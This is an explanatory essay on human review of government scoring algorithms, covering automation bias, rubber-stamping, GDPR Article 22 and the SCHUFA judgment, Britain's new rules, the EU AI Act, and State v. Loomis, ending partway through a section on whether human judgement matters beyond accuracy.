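# Human oversight of government algorithms: rubber stamps, success measures and incentives

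## What human oversight of government algorithms means

Public bodies use algorithms to score, rank and sort people. The output can affect whether a benefit claim is treated as possible fraud, which jobseeker gets a training place, which family a child-protection team investigates, or whether a defendant goes home before trial. Many laws allow this only if an official looks at the output and can change it. Human oversight, in this sense, means that an official, the reviewer, judges a particular output before it takes effect on a person, or in some schemes afterwards. Policy documents often call this arrangement a "human in the loop". *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as fast becoming the default safeguard in American plans for AI in government.

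### An ordinary case

In Britain, someone who has just claimed Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, can ask for an advance to cover bills until the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to check these requests for fraud before it pays, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official public record of the system. The legal magazine Counsel reports that the department trained the model on its data about past fraudulent claims. The model gives each claimant a risk score, and a caseworker reviews by hand any request that scores above a threshold. No decision is automatic, according to the National Audit Office's account as summarised by the news site UKAuthority.

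According to a DWP fairness assessment, new claimants received 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024 to 2025. That is about £570 each, a small sum for the state but probably not for the claimant. Over three years, staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged as high-risk, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* In all of these cases, the caseworker and the model agreed. To judge the caseworkers' review, one would also need to know how many flagged requests they paid anyway and how many of the 7,000 refusals were right.

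If the caseworker pays an advance that the model marked as risky, she has made an override, a decision that departs from the algorithm's output. Other algorithms recommend an action instead of flagging a risk. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, give the example of an employment service whose algorithm predicts a jobseeker's chance of finding work from features such as age, gender and care duties, then recommends a measure, such as paying for a course. An official who knows the labour market but is not an expert in algorithms makes the final choice. On a standard machine-learning dataset, Tschiatschek and colleagues found that a reviewer who could depart from only a limited number of recommendations still had a significant effect on the overall result. That effect can work for or against the goals for which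 the agency chose the algorithm.

Rubber-stamping means formally approving an algorithm's outputs without exercising judgement on them. A reviewer who reads every file with care may still find that the algorithm is nearly always right, so frequent agreement does not prove rubber-stamping. An official with too many files may rubber-stamp even outputs that she privately doubts.

All these terms concern single cases. Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, also limits human oversight to single cases. His definition includes a judge who decides whether to follow a risk score, but not a public task force that examines the scoring system as a whole.

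### Automation bias

Even officials with time to spare may show automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated output and check less than they otherwise would. This can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's advice although it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. A caseworker makes a commission error, for example, by refusing an honest claimant because of a high score when papers in the file would have cleared him. Omission errors are harder to detect in a scheme like DWP's, because staff receive the high-scoring cases and have no occasion to look at the low-scoring ones.

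Linda Skitka measured both errors in one experiment, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

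Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them never followed any. Overconfidence in the aid doesn't seem to explain this, because the students guessed that it caught about 81 per cent of events, when it actually caught 94 per cent.

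The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid was right, the aided group got 83.03 correct against 71.85, which more than made up for its worse results on the other twelve. So an automated system can raise the average quality of people's decisions while making them much worse at catching its mistakes. This is awkward for government reviewers, because catching mistakes is a large part of their legal role.

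A joystick task done by students is quite different from the work of welfare officers, but the same pattern appears in other settings. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that alerts prescribers to errors. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6 per cent. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7 per cent more errors than they did without the software.

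The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the same bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. People overlook signs that something is wrong, or they assume the system's judgement is better than their own. The size and persistence of the effect appear to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability, which suggests that an agency has some control over it. Training helps but, on the evidence Green reviews, does not remove the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias named in the EU's AI Act.

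### Why governments want both a score and an official

The demand for both consistent treatment and attention to the individual case long predates machine learning. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied public employees such as police officers, teachers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who deal with citizens face to face and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. He argued that their combined decisions are the policy the public actually gets, whatever the legislature wrote.

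More rules do not remove this discretion. Lipsky observed that welfare regulations were encyclopedic and constantly changing, so officials could apply them only selectively. Many situations are also too complicated for a set format. People want some discretion to remain, because they ask public agencies for both impartiality and "compassion for special circumstances". Reformers therefore try both to reduce discretion and to expand it, sometimes within one service. Lipsky's example is emergency health care, where some planners were writing a fixed procedure for ambulance dispatch while others wanted to replace untrained admission clerks with health professionals who would be more sensitive to each patient's problem. He thought society was not ready to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats".

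But Lipsky did not idealise the officials. Their jobs contain what he calls a "built-in contradiction", because the agency expects them to respond to individuals while huge caseloads force them to process people in bulk. They cope by using shortcuts and simplifications, which at best are fair and workable and at worst amount to favouritism and stereotyping.

The case for using an algorithm is roughly that it applies the same procedure to every file and, as Green notes, there is evidence that algorithms can make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. But many of the algorithms governments use have had high error rates or have been biased against women, minorities and people on low incomes. An algorithm also cannot adapt its rule to a case its designers never imagined. Adding a human reviewer seems to be a way to keep the consistency while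 guarding against errors, bias and inflexibility, but Green questions whether one official can do both at once.

Lipsky's account also suggests a more practical worry, though he had little reason to spell it out in 1980. Officials with too much work look for shortcuts, and they are very likely to rely on a computed score because the agency itself supplies and approves it.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

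To learn what governments ask of these officials, Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, followed leads from academic work and news coverage, and collected documents from the vendors and managers of some controversial American risk tools. He kept the 41 documents that discussed how people should use or oversee an algorithm. Of these, 23 were passed or proposed legislation and eight were guidance from government or government-appointed bodies. The other ten were manuals, policies and court cases about the risk scores used in American criminal justice and about the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. Green read each document for its central principle and found three approaches.

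| Approach to human oversight | Legislation | Guidance | Documents on US risk tools | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Stress human discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 8 | 10 | 41 |

The laws in the top row restrict decisions that a machine makes with no human involvement, or attach protections to them. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Twelve of these laws let a person ask for human intervention after the decision, so the definition of human oversight has to include review after the fact. Green sees an obvious loophole in such laws. Read literally, the restriction doesn't apply if a human is even nominally involved, so an agency has an incentive to add a rubber stamp.

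Under the documents that stress discretion, the official remains free to depart from the algorithm. These include Canada's directive for federal agencies, the manuals for the American risk tools, and two state supreme court rulings that allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion.

The seven documents that call for "meaningful" input recognize that human involvement can be superficial, but none defines the term precisely. Together, they suggest that the reviewer must understand how the algorithm works, be able to disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on its output.

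Green did not draw a random sample of the world's policies, so his counts are weak evidence of how common each approach is. Ten of the 14 discretion documents are in the survey because he searched for material on tools that were already notorious. Of the 20 laws on solely automated decisions, 11 are the GDPR, its sister directive on law enforcement, or national laws in Europe that follow them. The survey also stops at 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. It is still good evidence that these three approaches exist and of how each one works.

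Green concludes from the survey and a review of research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Green also concludes that the policies make faulty systems look safe, so agencies adopt tools they should have fixed or rejected.

Green's first conclusion describes the "vast majority" of the research, not all of it, and he cites at least one study that found otherwise, in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their tool's errors. His second conclusion depends partly on the first, since a safeguard that worked would justify some of the confidence people place in it. But he also argues that excellent reviewers would still lend respectability to an algorithm that violates people's rights even when it is accurate.

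### What the critics find missing

Critics mainly complain that human oversight has no measure of success and that officials lack the means and the incentive to disagree with the algorithm. Green writes that human oversight policies "lack a clear goal or measure of success". Even the documents that require meaningful review give no standard for judging whether a particular arrangement provides it. An agency can therefore report that an official looked at every case without knowing whether this helped anyone.

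Officials need formal authority to disagree with an algorithm, and most of those in high-stakes settings already have it. They also need time, information about the case that the algorithm did not use, and some grounds for thinking that they know better, all of which are harder to provide. Green, drawing on older research into automation, points out that it is odd for an agency to buy a system because it predicts better than the staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Tschiatschek and colleagues complain that a large share of the research on algorithmic decisions never specifies whether the human in the loop can influence the outcome.

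Spatola argues that productivity targets, time pressure and approval from superiors can make it rational for an official to rely on the machine rather than disagree with it. For example, if the caseworker accepts the flag on an advance, the file is closed. If she overrides it, she has to find time to look into the claim, and she may have to explain herself later if it turns out to be fraudulent.

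## What current laws ask of the human reviewer

For anyone setting up a review, the table shows who reviews, what that person may change, what training and information they get, what evidence must show that the review works, and who checks. It covers the GDPR, Britain's new rules, the EU's AI Act and a consultation document in which the Dutch data protection authority tried to explain what meaningful human involvement is. The Dutch document is advice, so an agency can depart from it without breaking the law.

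| Question | GDPR Article 22, with the European regulators' guidelines | UK rules since February 2026 | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Dutch consultation document, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reviews? | Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision | Someone whose involvement is "meaningful" | Competent, trained staff with sufficient authority | Someone with the skills to make the decision and a general grasp of the algorithm, or a team |
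| What may they change? | The decision, after considering all relevant data | Nothing specific in the definition | They can disregard or override the output, or stop the system | They can reject the output and bring in other factors |
| What training and information? | Nothing specific in Article 22 | Nothing specific in the definition | Training, and enough information to understand the system's limits | Training on the algorithm's inputs, limits and error rate, and on automation bias |
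| What evidence that it works? | A record of how much human involvement there is, and at what stage | Nothing specific in the definition | No measure of the reviewer's results | Suggested counts and tests, with no pass mark |
| Who checks? | National data protection authorities, then the courts | The Information Commissioner's Office | A regulator, with the main duties starting on 2 December 2027 | The agency itself |

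### What the GDPR forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union read this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. According to guidelines by the Article 29 Working Party, a joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, legal effects include the denial of a social benefit such as child or housing benefit, so the article covers much of what a welfare agency does.

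There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards. Under each exception, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. A contract or explicit consent will rarely fit a benefit refusal or a fraud check, so a public body that wants to automate such decisions will usually need a statute.

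Its other option is to have an official review the algorithm's output. In the Working Party's example, an automated process produces a recommendation, and a person reviews it and considers other factors before making the final decision. That decision is not "based solely" on automated processing, so the prohibition does not apply.

### Why a nominal reviewer pays

If a decision falls outside Article 22, the agency does not need a statute or another exception to make it. The agency also avoids some extra duties towards the person, such as giving "meaningful information about the logic involved" and arranging for a human to look at the case on request.

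The Working Party points out that an organisation must tell people that it profiles them and bases decisions on the profile, whether or not a human takes part. People can also object to profiling that a public body does as part of its official tasks, and the body must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds. But someone whose decision was rubber-stamped may still be worse off than someone who got an openly automated decision, because the second person can insist on a human review.

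Regulators themselves recommend adding people to the decision process. PANELFIT, a European project that produced guidance on data protection, quotes the Working Party's advice to organisations that want to fully automate high-impact decisions but have no exception to rely on. They should not automate the decisions fully, but they can still use profiling by "significantly increasing the level of human intervention". This advice is sensible if the added intervention is real, but an agency under pressure to save money has a reason to choose the cheapest version, an official who clicks "approve".

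The Netherlands is an example of the incentive in government. Its tax administration, benefits service and customs use automated tools to select people for a closer look. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised that public bodies may make such selections without specific legislation, provided that they have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). An official answer to parliamentary questions adds two limits (Tweede Kamer, 2025). An agency may use the selection only to decide whether it needs to act, for example by making an inquiry, and the person may face consequences only after staff have handled the case manually, with meaningful human intervention.

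An agency with a reviewer in place can therefore go ahead without asking parliament for a law. This gives the three Dutch agencies a strong reason to call whatever review they have "meaningful", though it doesn't show that they use rubber stamps.

The Working Party wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatic profiles "without any actual influence on the result", it said, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture", so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it happens, in its data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data. *Evaluating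 human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), likewise requires active participation with "a certain degree of relevance and capacity".

This closes the loophole in practice only if someone outside the agency discovers that the official has no influence, and they would have to start from the agency's own record. The person affected is often badly placed to complain. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, notes that people may not even know that an automated system is deciding about them.

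### How far the SCHUFA judgment closes the gap

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after a private German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

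OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The Court of Justice answered in December 2023, more than five years after her complaint.

The Court held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA produced the score by automated means. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is low. The Court concluded that when a score plays such a "determining role", producing it counts as the decision. Article 22 therefore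 prohibits producing the score unless an exception applies.

The Court also explained that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scores to OQ, and the bank could not explain them because it generally does not have the information.

This weakens the legal position of anyone who relies on a nominal reviewer. It did not help SCHUFA that a separate organisation made the final choice and was legally free to lend OQ the money. The outcome depended on how much weight the score carried in practice. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that caseworkers almost always follow could count as the decision, even if a caseworker signs the letter.

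The extension to government is less certain than it looks, however. The Court based its worry about circumvention on a situation with three parties, in which one company scores a person and another makes the decision. When an agency runs its own model and employs its own reviewers, there are only two parties, and the agency has the information that the bank lacked. This removes one of the Court's reasons, although the point about a "determining role" seems to apply just as well.

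The result also depended heavily on the facts. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, observes, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the scores. "In almost all cases" was enough, but the Court set no threshold. A court that looked at a scheme like DWP's screening of Universal Credit advances would want to know how many flagged requests the caseworkers paid anyway. (Britain has left the EU, so the judgment does not bind its courts in any case.)

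The SCHUFA test also treats careful officials who agree with a good algorithm the same as officials who rubber-stamp. This makes sense because the Court was asking who had really made the decision. But an agency could pass the test by having its staff override the algorithm more often, even if many of the overrides were mistakes.

A public body that loses the argument about its reviewer may still be able to use its algorithm, because a legislature can authorise the automated decision. According to the Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court left the Wiesbaden judges to assess whether German law already contained a valid exception. Such a law must include safeguards. Drawing on the GDPR's preamble, the Court listed sound statistical procedures, measures to minimise errors and correct inaccurate data, and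 protection against discriminatory effects. People affected by an openly automated system with these safeguards may well be better protected than people who depend on an official with no time to read the file.

### What the Dutch regulator thinks makes review meaningful

The guidelines' short list of authority, competence and relevant data leaves much to interpretation. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which the regulator put out for consultation that March, starts by acknowledging that no one has fully defined the term. It then sets out questions about the reviewer, the technology, the process and the organisation. The Dutch government website Digital Government reported the regulator's finished guidelines that July in *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

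According to the consultation document, the reviewer needs the knowledge to make the decision and at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. Without that understanding, she would have to redo the whole assessment to weigh the output. When no single person has both kinds of knowledge, as sometimes happens in medicine, the regulator suggests a team in which the person who decides works with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm.

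The reviewer must also be free to look beyond the algorithm's data. For example, a payment may look like fraud because someone misplaced a comma, or an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. A human would quickly understand either case if she could see the file and act on it. The regulator warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers are not free to judge which information matters. It adds that an interface offering only "yes" or "no" can prevent officials from tailoring solutions to the person, as they could before the algorithm was introduced.

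It also matters when the reviewer gets involved. If she only checks a finished output and cannot tell how the algorithm produced it, the decision has in effect already been made, and the algorithm may have a "decisive role". This is close to the SCHUFA test, applied inside a single organisation. But the regulator does not rule out review at the end, because a thorough analysis before the final decision can still be meaningful.

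The document's section on training covers which inputs matter most, which groups the algorithm may flag more often, how often it makes mistakes and how to reject its output. Some binding law also requires training. The document cites an Austrian administrative case in which the court required the organisation to train and instruct its staff not to accept the algorithm's results uncritically.

The regulator suggests gathering evidence by counting overrides, tracking complaints and occasionally testing reviewers with planted errors. It does not say what result would be good enough, and it stresses that the document "is not a checklist".

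The regulator's advice on risk selection, issued five months before the consultation document, allowed agencies to use an algorithm to decide whom to question, as long as a human handled the case before any consequences followed. The consultation document fits poorly with that advice because it acknowledges that further investigation "could significantly impact" a person, and Article 22 applies to decisions with significant effects. If being investigated is itself a serious burden, a reviewer who sees the case only after the selection is too late to prevent it.

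### Britain's move from a ban to safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has now rewritten this part. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D for decisions from 5 February 2026 onwards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

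The new law writes meaningful review into the statute, whereas in the EU the idea comes from guidelines. The version for law enforcement, in the part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *AI and recruitment*, a briefing by the law firm Edwin Coe, gives the same test for automated decisions in general. A minister or an agency can therefore no longer argue from the wording alone that any human involvement is enough.

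The change probably also weakens the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, because a British public body that admits to automating a decision no longer has to fit it into a narrow exception. Some incentive remains, since a decision with meaningful human involvement still falls outside the new safeguards. Automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as the health records that benefit agencies often hold, are also subject to separate conditions.

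It is still unclear how much review is enough. On 31 March, the ICO published draft guidance for comment, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Edwin Coe expected the final text later in the year, and then a statutory code of practice. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) reported uncertainty about the scope of the rules and evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

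### The AI Act and the American states

Under the GDPR and the British rules, human involvement determines whether a set of protections applies. The EU's AI Act instead requires effective human oversight of any system it classes as high-risk, whether or not the final decision is automated. The high-risk list includes uses in employment, credit, education and the administration of justice.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability for failed oversight, describes how the EU AI Act divides oversight duties between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, guard against automation bias, and reject an output or shut the system down. Article 26 requires the organisation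 using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. Article 13 requires instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limitations (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*).

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, which were open for comment until 23 June 2026, a public body would not take a system out of the high-risk class by placing a person between the output and the decision if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, considers this standard difficult to apply because it concerns what a person is capable of, which a regulator cannot observe directly. The regulator can observe that the organisation assigned and trained someone, but that is little evidence of whether the person would catch a mistake.

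These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Commission has also withdrawn a proposed directive that would have changed civil procedure to deal with problems of evidence about AI. Until December 2027, someone in the EU who suspects that an official rubber-stamped an algorithm's output will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

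Several US states are writing rules for their own agencies. Spatola cites a brief by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, on the frameworks that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building, which combine inventories of AI systems, impact assessments, central governance and human review. He welcomes these but thinks the wider policy debate frames accountability too formally, in terms of whether the agency disclosed the system, whether anyone carried out an assessment, and whether a human can technically intervene. An agency could meet all three conditions while its officials approve every output.

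### Do these laws define success?

Green and other critics say that human oversight policies lack a measure of success. This claim is easier to test if we separate legal duties about the reviewer from legal duties about what the review achieves.

Most of the duties above concern the reviewer. The GDPR and the British rules require an agency to involve a human if it wants to avoid the rules for automated decisions. The European guidelines and Article 26 of the AI Act also require the reviewer to have authority and some form of competence. An agency that gives its officials no power to change an output would fail these requirements. But an official who is present, has authority and is well trained can still miss most of the algorithm's errors. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors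 they made with AI assistance, despite their medical training.

Some duties concern results, but they are either very general or apply to the algorithm. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, human oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, but the agency has no way to tell whether the review has achieved this. Teodorescu and colleagues similarly complain that the Act mentions fairness without specifying a metric. The safeguards that the Court of Justice listed in SCHUFA include minimising errors, but they apply to decisions that a law allows an agency to automate. An agency that avoids Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a reviewer also avoids those safeguards, although it must still meet the GDPR's general requirement of accurate data.

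The Working Party's phrase "actual influence on the result" is probably the closest thing to a test of results, but a reviewer could satisfy its wording while making decisions worse. Suppose an algorithm is right nine times out of ten, and a reviewer reverses one output in ten at random. She influences the results, but about nine out of ten of her reversals will replace a correct output with a wrong one.

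As critics say, none of these laws requires an agency to show that its reviewers improve decisions. But at least since the European guidelines and the British Act, the laws have required more than a human presence.

Lawmakers have a reasonable excuse for leaving the standard open, because government decisions vary so much. The Dutch regulator declines to say how many minutes a review should take, since this depends on the context and a decision with smaller consequences may need less time. It also considers meaningful review easier to organise for a simple rule-based algorithm than for machine learning. An official who checks an advance of £570 should not have to follow the same procedure as one who decides whether to investigate a family. A fixed quota of overrides would be even worse than a uniform procedure, because it would push officials to reverse correct outputs whenever the algorithm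 was performing well.

This is a good argument against a single number for every agency, but a much weaker one against requiring each agency to choose a measure that suits its own decisions, set a target before it starts and report the results. The GDPR already takes roughly this approach to data protection in general. It sets broad principles, such as accuracy, and makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply. A similar duty for human review would keep the standard flexible and give regulators something to check besides job titles and training records. It would also help show whether the uneven practice that the ICO reports comes from agencies that do not know what the law expects or from agencies that know and do not comply.

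## Deciding what the reviewer is for

An agency can train its reviewers and give them full authority without deciding what it wants from them. Green attributes the lack of a measure of success to the tension between consistency and discretion. A policy that asks for both, without saying which matters more when they conflict, gives the reviewer no way to succeed, because each override makes treatment less consistent and each agreement makes it less tailored to the individual.

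Green gives the example of Austria's public employment service, which promotes its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise. But when critics point to the algorithm's limits, the service describes the output as only a "second opinion" that staff must review. An official there could reasonably wonder whether overriding the algorithm corrects a mistake or makes the decision less objective.

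### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, one of the two rulings in his survey that allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing. In early 2013, Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five crimes connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the judge could still consider them when sentencing him.

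The judge received a background report with a risk assessment from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a person's criminal record and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, for the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The scores show how people with similar histories tend to behave. Northpointe keeps the formula secret. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

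The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS denied him due process because he could not check its secret formula, because he was entitled to an individual sentence rather than one based on group data, and because the program took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) wrote for the court that judges may consider a COMPAS score when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, or set conditions such as drug tests. They may not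 use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

The court required any background report with a COMPAS score to carry five warnings:

- Northpointe does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
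- The scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

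The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge said that it "would have been exactly the same" without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If a judge sees scores for a hundred defendants and gives each the sentence he would have given anyway, the scores have kept nobody out of prison and prevented no crime, however accurate they are. Scores can improve sentences, as the court hoped, only if they change some of them.

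The court's own list of permitted uses has a similar problem. A judge who diverts someone from prison because of a low score has used the score to help decide whether that person goes to prison.

### A defence of the court

The best defence of the court is that a score can be "not determinative" and still have an effect. It can change the sentence when the other factors are evenly matched, even if it could not have justified that sentence alone. Chief Justice Roggensack drew a similar distinction in a concurring opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Scores can also change the conditions of supervision without affecting the choice between prison and probation.

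The trial judge's remark also matters less than Green suggests. On appeal, it helped to show whether the score had harmed Loomis, whose own lawyer said he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. A court can find that evidence made no difference in one case without barring it from affecting others. The judge also said he had used the score to corroborate his findings. This is a real use if a low score would have made him reconsider. His remark leaves that possibility open, because he compared his sentence only with the one he would have imposed without a score.

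These points show that the court left COMPAS some use, but Green's objection still holds for the decision that mattered most to Loomis, prison or probation. The score can help a judge make that decision only if it sometimes settles a close case, and letting it do so comes very close to what the court prohibited. A judge's own account of how much the score mattered is also weak evidence of its influence. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk in simulated cases, and he reports that people do not realise this is happening.

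*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the warnings neither name the critical studies nor indicate how strong the criticism is, so a judge cannot know how far to discount a score. It also notes that the court made judges "a bias check on a tool itself designed to correct judges' biases". Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, admitted that the court had not understood COMPAS. She wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

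Wisconsin's corrections department is more definite. According to guidance Bradley quotes, staff can expect to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not capture. This at least gives overrides a purpose, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular override was right.

### Four purposes of review

An agency can reasonably want both consistency and discretion, as long as it says where each applies. To specify this, it has to decide which of at least four purposes its reviewers serve.

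| Purpose | Success | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct errors | Fewer wrong decisions than the algorithm would make alone | Wrong outputs get through, or the reviewer replaces correct ones |
| Weigh facts the algorithm omits | Relevant facts outside the algorithm's data affect the decision, in the same way for similar people | The reviewer ignores these facts, or counts again what the algorithm has already counted |
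| Respect the person's claim to a human judgement | Someone with the power to decide considers the person's own account | Nobody considers it, even if the result is correct |
| Make someone answerable | A named official can give the real reasons and put mistakes right | The official cannot explain the decision, or takes the blame for things she could not control |

Correcting errors is the simplest purpose to explain. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. This purpose assumes that there is a right answer and that the agency can eventually find it. An agency can check fairly easily whether a flag belongs on someone's record, but it is much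 harder to learn whether a man in prison would have reoffended if he had been free.

Weighing facts the algorithm leaves out is a different task, because the algorithm may have made no mistake. COMPAS estimates risk and treatment needs, but a sentence is also meant to punish and deter. A judge might accept that a defendant is high-risk and still decide that prison would be out of proportion to a minor crime. If the defendant then reoffends, the score was right, but the judge may have been right too. An agency that counts every such case as a reviewer's error will discourage its reviewers from weighing the facts it asked them to weigh.

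Green answers that if an algorithm ignores something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. That is good advice when the missing fact is common and easy to record. But no agency can list every unusual circumstance in advance, and Green himself thinks discretion is most valuable in cases that are hard to classify beforehand.

A recent plan in Nevada shows how unclear the purpose of a review can be. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes how software would read the transcripts and evidence from hearings on unemployment benefits and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify each claim. A human referee would sign the recommendation if she agreed. Otherwise she would revise it, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The plan aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

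The referee's signature gives the claimant someone to hold responsible, but if the five minutes include the review, the referee will struggle to give her own reasons for the ruling. The investigations could help the agency correct errors by showing whether the referee or the software was right. Referees could also learn from them that disagreeing with the software leads to trouble. The agency would have to say which purpose the scheme is meant to serve before anyone could judge whether it works.

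### Whether review matters when it does not improve accuracy

The claim to a human judgement is the most disputed of the four purposes, because a review could respect it without making decisions more accurate. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends a version of it based on individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this idea. A predictive algorithm generalises from earlier cases, so making it more accurate would not remove his objection.

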